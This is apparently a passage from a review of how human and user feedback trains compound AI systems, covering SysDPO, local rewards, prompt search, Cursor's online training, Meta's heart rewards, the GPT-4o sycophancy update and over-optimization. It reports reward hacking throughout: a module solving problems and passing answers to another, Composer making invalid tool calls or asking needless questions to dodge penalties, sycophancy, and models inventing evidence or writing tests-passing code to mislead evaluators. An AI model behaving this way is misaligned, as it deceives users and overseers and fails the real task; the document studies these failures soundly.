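and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People did better than the AI on this part of the work although they were worse at the job as a whole, and they had to rate only 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which flatters the result a little, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

In a later round, people also saw the AI's search results and quotations. Their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice probably explains some of the improvement, since many of these raters had done the task before. When Jain and colleagues compared separate groups at the same time, the quotations raised individual accuracy by only four points, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Once raters had more practice, the quotations made no significant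 difference, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than raters who worked unaided.

Routing works only if low confidence is a good predictor of the AI's mistakes. Based on the published figures, the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of those. People never saw these 125, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Having people also check a random sample of the confident ratings would show how common such mistakes are, though it would not catch most of them.

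## How does a judgement of the final output improve the right component?

Even an accurate judgement of the final output doesn't show which component to change. This is the credit assignment problem, which *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) traces to a 1961 paper by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods for handling it when training LLMs, which assign credit to units ranging from single words to whole teams of agents.

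Wang and colleagues developed SysDPO, a method for training compound systems. Their example of the angry cats showed that an LLM and an image model can each do their job while the sequence fails. In another of their examples, a user asks for a series of pictures of a lake as the ice increases. The LLM writes three captions: a summer lake, the same lake with a thin layer of ice starting to form, and the lake frozen solid. The image model draws one picture for each caption, but the first two pictures show no clear increase in ice.

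The writer could have described a more obvious middle stage, or the image model could have made thin ice easier to see. The user's judgement doesn't show which of these changes was needed, but SysDPO has to learn from it.

### From a preference to a training signal

SysDPO learns from preference pairs and starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model gives each output a hidden reward r, a number for how good the judge finds it. The difference between two rewards determines how often the judge prefers one output to the other:

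P(z beats z′) = exp(r(x, z)) / [exp(r(x, z)) + exp(r(x, z′))] = σ(r(x, z) − r(x, z′))

Here x is the request, z and z′ are the two outputs, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each output wins half the time. An output whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%.

The model therefore allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse output, but it treats real disagreement between judges as the same kind of error. If 60% of travellers prefer a cheap itinerary and 40% prefer a nonstop one, the model gives the cheap one a reward 0.4 higher, as though every traveller slightly preferred it.

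Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs without the separate reward model that RLHF usually needs. It relies on a mathematical result about RLHF's penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. For the model that best balances high rewards against this penalty,

r(x, z) = β log [p(z | x) / p̄(z | x)] + C(x)

In this equation, p(z | x) is the probability that the model being trained produces z in response to x, and p̄(z | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy frozen before training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, log is the natural logarithm, and C(x) depends only on the request. We can therefore infer an output's reward from how much more likely the model has become to produce it.

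Since C(x) is the same for both outputs, it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for one pair, where z_w is the preferred output and z_l the rejected one:

m = β log [p(z_w | x) / p̄(z_w | x)] − β log [p(z_l | x) / p̄(z_l | x)]

L = −log σ(m)

Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin m is 0 and the loss L is log 2, or about 0.69. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which makes preferred outputs more likely relative to rejected ones.

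### SysDPO gives each component its own term

DPO is hard to apply to a compound system for two reasons. First, p(z | x) is now a probability for the whole system, and many different captions could have led to the same pictures, so calculating it means summing over every possible set of captions. Second, engineers usually train a chain of neural networks by passing small corrections backwards from the output, but text between components blocks these corrections because a word can't be changed by a small amount.

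SysDPO avoids both problems by recording the captions and treating them as part of the result. Wang and colleagues first draw the system as a graph in which each node is a piece of data rather than a component, and the arrows show what each piece depends on. The request x leads to captions y₁, y₂ and y₃, and each caption leads to its own picture, z₁, z₂ or z₃.

They then use the graph to split up the probability of the whole run, s, which contains all the captions and pictures:

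p(s | x) = p₁(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) × p₂(z₁ | y₁) × p₂(z₂ | y₂) × p₂(z₃ | y₃)

The writer's probabilities are p₁ and the image model's are p₂. The split is valid because each picture depends only on its own caption.

Finally, they put this product into the DPO loss. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each component gets a separate term. Let a be the writer's log-ratio, log (p₁ / p̄₁), and b the image model's, added up over the three pictures. The margin becomes

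m = β [(a_w + b_w) − (a_l + b_l)]

and the loss is still −log σ(m). Each term involves one model and the output it actually produced, so training can adjust both models without passing anything back through the text. An image model's exact probabilities are too hard to calculate, so Wang and colleagues replace the loss with an upper bound, based on how well the model removes noise from a picture.

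Suppose β is 0.5. In the preferred run, the log-ratios are +0.2 for the first stage and +0.1 for the second. In the rejected run, they are −0.1 and +0.3. Then

m = 0.5 × [(0.2 + 0.1) − (−0.1 + 0.3)] = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

L = −log σ(0.05) ≈ 0.67

The loss has barely fallen from its starting value of 0.69. The first stage now favours its output in the preferred run by 0.3, but the second stage favours its output in the rejected run by 0.2, which cancels most of the first stage's gain.

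Training pushes both stages equally hard rather than concentrating on the second. The loss depends on all four log-ratios through the same margin, so its slope has the same size for each one, β × (1 − σ(m)), or about 0.24. Each stage moves towards what it did in the preferred run and away from what it did in the rejected run, whether or not that stage caused the difference. Similarly, a score shared across the parts of a single structured answer can penalise a part that did well, according to *AnchorCredit* (2026).

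### Why the pairs have to vary

One pair therefore can't show which stage was at fault. In the angry cats example, the captions for the successful set asked for cartoons, while those for the unsuccessful set asked for realistic pictures. Training on that pair alone would teach the writer to ask for cartoons as well as for clearer anger. If realistic pictures win in other pairs, the training effects for and against cartoons roughly cancel, leaving the features that winning runs share.

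A developer can also create informative pairs on purpose. If two runs use the same captions, a_w equals a_l and the writer's terms cancel, so only the image model learns from the comparison. In the travel assistant, a developer could show the traveller two itineraries built from the same dates and fares. Her choice would train only the component that combined them.

Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO can make a system's outputs match the judge's preferences, but only under ideal conditions, including unlimited data in which every combination of intermediate and final outputs could appear. No real dataset is like that, but the need to cover every combination explains why varied runs should teach a system more than the same number of similar ones.

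### When nobody recorded the intermediate outputs

Most existing collections of preference pairs contain only requests and final answers. For these, Wang and colleagues use a variant called SysDPO-Sampling. They apply it to two language models, the first of which drafts an answer that the second rewrites. The first model generates a few likely but distinct drafts, and the method adds up the chances of reaching the answer through each one:

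p(z | x) ≈ sum over the drafts y of p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | x, y)

This sum goes into the DPO loss in place of the exact probability, and the first model writes new drafts after each training update.

Here the credit depends on which drafts lead to the better answer. Suppose the first model is equally likely to write draft A or draft B. The second model produces the preferred answer 3% of the time after A and 1% after B, and the rejected answer 1% of the time after either. Draft A then accounts for three quarters of the preferred answer's probability but only half of the rejected answer's, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. If the second model ignored the drafts, these shares would be equal and the first model would learn nothing.

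This is close to what a developer wants to know, but the drafts the system generates are only guesses at how it might have reached an answer that somebody else wrote. If none of the sampled drafts would plausibly lead to that answer, the estimate is poor.

### What SysDPO achieved, and who did the judging

Wang and colleagues tested the version with recorded captions on requests for three pictures in which something, such as brightness or coldness, gradually increases.

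| Training | Sequences in the right order (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | −0.20 |
| None, but choosing the best of four sequences | 67 | 0.16 |
| Image model only | 38 | −0.03 |
| Writer only | 65 | 0.23 |
| Both | 73 | 0.25 |

Most of the gain came from the writer, probably because the image model can do little with captions that don't suit it. Choosing the best of four finished sequences worked about as well as training the writer, but it requires generating four times as many images. The same score was also used both to choose the sequence and to measure the result. The 32% may also overstate what training achieved, because Wang and colleagues attribute it to a system with the image model Stable Diffusion XL, but they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5.

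No person judged the pictures. A regressor, a program trained to estimate visual qualities, rated each picture from 0 to 1 on the quality in question. If the ratings of the three pictures are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the score of the sequence is

(q₃ − q₁) − |q₂ − (q₁ + q₃)/2|

which rewards a large increase and a middle picture about halfway between the others. This formula chose the preferred sequence in all 6,000 training pairs and also supplied the average scores in the table.

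A person might have judged some sequences differently. In one example of a success after training, the request was for a lake with increasingly thick ice. The trained writer's captions described a summer lake, then an autumn lake with no ice yet, and then a lake under thick ice. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a smooth progression, but the captions don't describe the ice getting gradually thicker.

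In the second experiment, one copy of the small language model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat drafted answers to questions and another rewrote them. GPT-4-turbo compared the pair's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset and with those the same system gave before training, when it relied only on prompts.

| Training | Wins against the prompted system (%) | Wins against the dataset's preferred answers (%) |
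|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.8 |
| Each model separately, with ordinary DPO | 57.3 | 16.6 |
| First model only, with SysDPO | 60.4 | 16.0 |
| Second model only, with SysDPO | 63.9 | 18.1 |
| Both models, with SysDPO | 66.4 | 19.8 |

Joint training did best on both measures, and its nine-point lead over separate training is encouraging. But the test had only 193 questions, so each win rate in the middle column could be off by about seven points. Even the best system lost to the dataset's preferred answers four times out of five. The number of sampled drafts made little difference, and two did as well as four. In a smaller test with three models, the trained system beat its untrained version 58% of the time.

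Wang and colleagues describe the preferred answers in this dataset as human-labelled, but people don't seem to have compared the answers. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling software company Argilla, explains that the creators of the original dataset assumed the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always better. *Intel Neural-Chat 7b*, a community post on Hugging Face, reports that the weaker model Llama-2-13b-chat also generated answers for the dataset, presumably the rejected ones. The dataset contains 12,859 pairs, about a tenth of the 129,000 that Wang and colleagues report.

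Argilla had GPT-4-turbo rate both answers in each pair. GPT-4-turbo rated the "rejected" answer higher in about 2,000 pairs and rated another 4,000 as ties, so its ratings failed to confirm nearly half of the original labels. Argilla reports that a model trained on 5,922 filtered pairs did better than one trained on the full set.

The two experiments show that judgements of a final output can improve several components at once, but not how well this works with human judgements, which would bring more disagreement and the shared biases described in the previous section.

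### A better score from the wrong component

A final score can also rise without each component getting better at its own job. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a system in which one model splits a question into simpler ones and a much smaller model answers them. They rewarded only correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 24% to 55%, but the share of simpler questions that already contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. The first model had learned to solve the problem itself and pass the answer to the second to copy.

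They call this role drift, and regard it as a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. To prevent it, they measured how much a model's role instructions affect its choice of each word:

u = log p(word | role instructions) − log p(word | neutral instructions)

During training, they penalised changes in u from its value before training, so the model could still improve, but its instructions had to keep influencing it in the same way. The share of questions containing the answer stayed at 14%, and accuracy reached only 30%. Averaged over three training runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared. The size of this loss depends on the strength of the penalty, since accuracy recovered to 35% at the strongest setting.

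In a second system, a reader model answered yes-or-no questions from a passage that a search tool had found. Cao and colleagues swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer. After ordinary training, the reader gave the new passage's answer only 59% of the time, close to the 51% expected from a reader that ignores passages. Adding the penalty raised this to 87% but lowered accuracy on the original questions from 45% to 38%.

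Someone who only wants correct answers to questions like these may prefer the drifted system. But a travel planner that used memorized fares from last month instead of the search results would also do well until the fares changed. The rewards in these experiments came from known answers, but a person who saw only the final answers could not have noticed the drift either.

### Other ways to reach the right component

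Other methods rely less on comparing whole runs, but they require different things from people and from the developer.

| Method | What a person could contribute in the travel example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| SysDPO | Choose the better of two finished trips | Access to the models' weights, and ideally a record of each run |
| Local rewards | Rate many finished trips | A way to rerun the system from any component |
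| Prompt search | Choose between results, round after round | Permission to change a prompt |
| Written hints | Identify the faulty step and explain what would help | Access to the weights |
| Interventions as labels | Step in when the assistant goes wrong | Access to the model's internal activity |

Optimas, a method by Wu and colleagues, gives each component its own score, called a local reward. To train a local reward, Optimas runs the system as far as that component and generates two candidate outputs there. It then completes the run several times from each candidate and marks the one with the better average result as preferred. Optimas trains the local reward on these pairs with a Bradley-Terry-style loss. In the travel assistant, this would mean comparing two versions of the planner's search instructions to see which leads to better trips.

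Across five systems, the local scores, which were based on running the rest of the system, identified the better candidate 78% of the time. GPT-4o, which judged the candidates from their text after seeing 20 examples, did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Optimas improved all five systems and beat the best alternative for each by an average of 11.9% in relative terms.

Training used known answers and automatic tests, rather than human ratings, to judge the final outputs. It took the equivalent of roughly 200 to 2,000 complete runs per system, so having people rate each result could require up to 2,000 ratings per system. The local scores can also pick up quirks of the final measure. One came to rate short outputs higher because the F1 measure penalises extra words. If people gave the final ratings, a local score might similarly come to reward a confident tone.

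A developer who can't change a closed model's weights can still change its prompt. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs only a user's choices between pairs of outputs. It generates many possible prompts and trains a small neural network on the choices, again using the Bradley-Terry model, to predict how good each prompt is. In each round, the user picks the better of two outputs, one from the prompt that looks best so far and one from a prompt that is promising but less certain.

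The accuracy of one prompt, meant to make a model name the larger of two animals, rose from 30% at the start to 55% after 60 rounds and 100% after 120. On another task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, the prompt still scored 0% after 60 rounds but reached 90% after 120. A program simulated all the choices from the prompts' measured accuracy. When Lin and colleagues made the simulated choices very noisy, the method lost its advantage over simpler ones.

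Real people may not complete 120 rounds. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), participants guided a system that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of pictures, and the researchers stopped each task after 20 rounds to save participants' time. *PrefPO* (2026) avoids the problem by having an LLM make the comparisons, but this optimises the prompt for the LLM's preferences rather than the user's.

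Lin and colleagues also tuned only one prompt at a time. Four components with 100 possible prompts each would give 100 million combinations. The developer could tune each prompt in turn, but the best wording for one component may depend on the others. An LLM could instead read the record of a run and decide which prompt to change. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation* warns that this process is hard to control, because nobody can see how the LLM assigns blame.

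Written hints can target a fault directly if somebody already knows where it is. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a coding agent whose runs could contain hundreds of tool calls. If the agent calls a nonexistent tool, it gets an error message and carries on, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then removes the hint and trains the model towards those new probabilities, for that step only.

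For example, if the model chooses the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 2% with it, training pushes the 30% towards 2%. A traveller's comment could serve as a hint if it identified the step, as in "check the date before you search", but her two-star rating could not. Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but it doesn't report how much the hints helped or whether people wrote them.

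### Interventions as labels

A person who steps in during a run shows roughly where the run went wrong. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, use such moments to look for the fault inside the model. They studied a small agent that receives requests such as "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and sometimes asks which draft the user means, although only one fits. The interventions came from a fixed rule that imitated a supervisor, but human annotators who checked the rule's verdicts agreed with it closely.

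The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model was about to ask a question. While the model was deciding, they shifted that activity in the direction the classifier had found. Across five models, this turned between 72% and 100% of the needless questions into actions. Shifts in random directions almost never did so.

In four of the five models, the internal activity also showed that the model had correctly classified the request as clear but still output a needless question. A developer who saw only these questions would probably have tried to train the models to identify clear requests, which they could already do.

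Finding the fault helped more with temporary corrections than with permanent ones. Zavattari and colleagues shifted one model's activity only when it recognised a clear request but was about to ask a question. Failures fell from 86–95 per 200 requests to 16–24. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made things slightly worse. For a permanent correction, retraining only the layers they had identified worked reliably on just one of the five models. Ordinary training on the corrections usually worked on the other four, but on that one it made the agent skip too many necessary questions.

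The researchers originally planned to study a different failure, in which agents asked again about something the user had already answered. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of cases. The behaviour disappeared when the surrounding software showed the agent its own previous question, so the software was the component that needed changing, and examining the model's internals would not have found the fault.

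## What happens when a system is trained on its users' reactions?

People often correct AI agents without intending to train them. A programmer deletes code that an assistant just wrote, or complains that it changed the wrong file, and the company behind the assistant can record both. It can turn these reactions into rewards, train the model on them, release the new version and collect reactions to that. The company doesn't have to hire raters, and the feedback comes from people doing real work. But the reward covers only what the software records, and the model can learn to increase it through behavior that nobody wanted.

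### How the loop works

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, ran such a loop on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next change as they type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

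0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is above zero only when p is above 25%. The model varies its behaviour, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit came mostly from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

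The calculation behind each update assumes that the data come from the current version of the model. After every update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and see how people react to it. With Tab, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied the approach to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The researchers prefer real users to simulated ones because programmers are much harder to simulate than their computers.

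Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Composer's code stayed in people's projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are small, and Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or margins of error. If users had expressed dissatisfaction in 10% of follow-ups before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. The measures are also indirect. Code can stay in a project because it works or because nobody has checked it.

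### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer's training also went wrong twice, both times because the model could avoid a penalty by not doing the work.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which fail if they are invalid. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Suppose a good result earns 1 and a bad one earns −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call receives no penalty because its example is left out of training. Each penalty makes real attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, other outputs become more likely, including the unpenalized invalid calls.

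Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't report how they discovered the problem.

In the other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the ask-or-guess rule also counts the burden of interrupting the user, which keeps a system from asking about everything. Cursor's reward included nothing to discourage questions as they became more common, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

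Tab's reward is also zero when it makes no suggestion. This works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, but someone who has asked Composer to change a program still needs the change if Composer does nothing.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users than in a simulation, but is also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, and nothing else reveals the problem. Real users want their code to work, so they complain or stop using the product when it doesn't. Each hack therefore shows developers a flaw in the reward. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

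That condition did not hold in either of Composer's failures. Both behaviours spread because the reward did not penalise them, however much they annoyed users. Cursor caught the excess questions by watching the editing rate, a measure the model was not successfully gaming. Such measures are available when a system has real users, but someone still has to choose and check them.

Users may also take a long time to notice some hacks. A travel planner rewarded whenever people kept their bookings could raise its score by choosing tickets they can't cancel.

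### Training for heart reactions

Composer's users were worse off when the model gamed its reward, but users may also encourage this behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot using the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

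| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often react with a heart to end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained for hearts said goodbye more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

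Composer asked too many questions and Meta's chatbot too few, because each reward favoured a different way of ending a turn. Meta's main problem was that a heart was a poor measure of how helpful a reply was. The reward model's scores had closely tracked the heart rates of ten earlier models (a correlation of 0.95), and real users did give the new versions more hearts. But only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, and it came with a 16% lower helpfulness score.

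Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week later. That is only a correlation, and they don't report whether the trained versions kept more users. They suggest rewarding hearts only where helpfulness stays high, but had not tried it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind involved OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

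The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report the effect of the thumbs data separately from that of the other changes.

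Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product. The new reward encouraged much the same reactions, so a flattering answer could do well in both training and the trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later said this decision was wrong.

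By Sunday, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Real users exposed the problem quickly, as Jackson and colleagues would predict, although trial users had earlier helped to hide it.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users look good, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, because a user who comes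 back after a month has had hundreds of replies, and her return doesn't show which ones helped.

Better models may not solve this by themselves. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes.

### Why more training can make a system worse

A system can improve at first and then get worse while its reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this by training language models against an imperfect reward model, in experiments first published in 2022. They used a second reward model, which played no part in training, to stand in for true quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes their graph of both scores against how far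 the trained model had moved from its starting point. The score used in training kept rising, while the other rose, levelled off and fell. The same thing happened when they did not train the language model but used the reward model to pick the best of many outputs.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a planner writes n itineraries and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. For 99% of itineraries, the score is correct and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The other 1% have a polished description and an impossible connection. They get a perfect score of 1, but their true quality is 0. The chance that a batch contains no bad itinerary is 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n good ones has an average quality of n/(n + 1), so

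average true quality = 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

| Itineraries to choose from | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

With few itineraries, the reward model mostly picks good ones over mediocre ones. With 100, the batch contains at least one impossible trip 63% of the time, and the reward model then always picks one. The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but a larger batch is more likely to include a trip it misjudges.

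Not every imperfect reward produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score makes all the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour outputs that the system can learn to produce.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

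Both judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers. Yang and colleagues found the pattern in models ranging from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports early gains and late reversals under AI judges. The reversals can go unnoticed when researchers report only the best version from each run.

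Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raised the score. Late in training, this raised the average score Claude gave on the science questions from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the model trained without this change had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping early would have helped more. To know when to stop, a developer needs a judge that isn't used in training, such as Claude, which cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini.

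Cursor reduces one source of over-optimization by collecting fresh reactions to each version, so the data always come from the current model. But at five hours per cycle, Cursor could update the model more than 100 times in a month. If the reward has a gap, as it did with the invalid tool calls, training on fresh data will keep teaching the model to exploit it.

### Can models learn to persuade evaluators?

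A model that exploits a person's weaknesses is more worrying than one that exploits a program's, because the person may be the last check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could teach a model to exploit people's weaknesses. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People judged the models' output from before and after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

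For the stories, the rewards came from reward models trained on human judgements, either general votes on chatbots or judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before and after (%) | Wrong outputs they approved before and after (%) |
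|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

People approved more of the trained models' outputs, but these were correct hardly more often. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write hard-to-read programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

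The set-up behind this well-known result had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models were not given the stories. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The training code also cut off about a third of the prompts in the programming task.

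Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general votes, but they used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so we don't know whether the new model's remaining errors were more persuasive.

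The finding that survives is narrower and applies to training against a judge who can't check the facts. Users of compound systems often can't, because they may see an itinerary but not the search results behind it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach models to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how often it happens when hired annotators provide the feedback.

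Other evidence suggests that training can make answers more satisfying but less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, it also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down doesn't explain what was wrong with a response, but users often do so in a later message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied comments such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users were using GPT models for everyday tasks, while LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing chatbots. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very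 little of it was positive.

To test whether the comments helped, the researchers took from each collection 1,000 conversations in which a user had complained. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, write two new answers to the original request, one based on the request alone and the other also given the original answer and the user's complaint. A reward model then scored both answers twice, once with the complaint included and once with only the original request. The table shows how often the answer named first scored higher.

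| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint known (%) | LMSYS, request only (%) | WildChat, complaint known (%) | WildChat, request only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against the original | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Answer using the complaint against the original | 89 | 61 | 84 | 46 |
| Answer using the complaint against the fresh answer | 48 | 19 | 44 | 9 |

GPT-4o mini usually beat the original answer, but the last row shows that this was mainly because it was a better model. Answers that used the complaint won slightly less than half the time against fresh ones, even when the reward model was given the complaint. When it was given only the request, they nearly always lost, perhaps because a reply that addresses a complaint can look odd or incomplete on its own. No user judged the new answers, so the people who complained might have preferred the ones that used their complaints.

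Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, clear questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench.

| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, using complaints | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, using complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
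| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to look for unstated wishes, which is a disadvantage when a request already spells out what the user wants.

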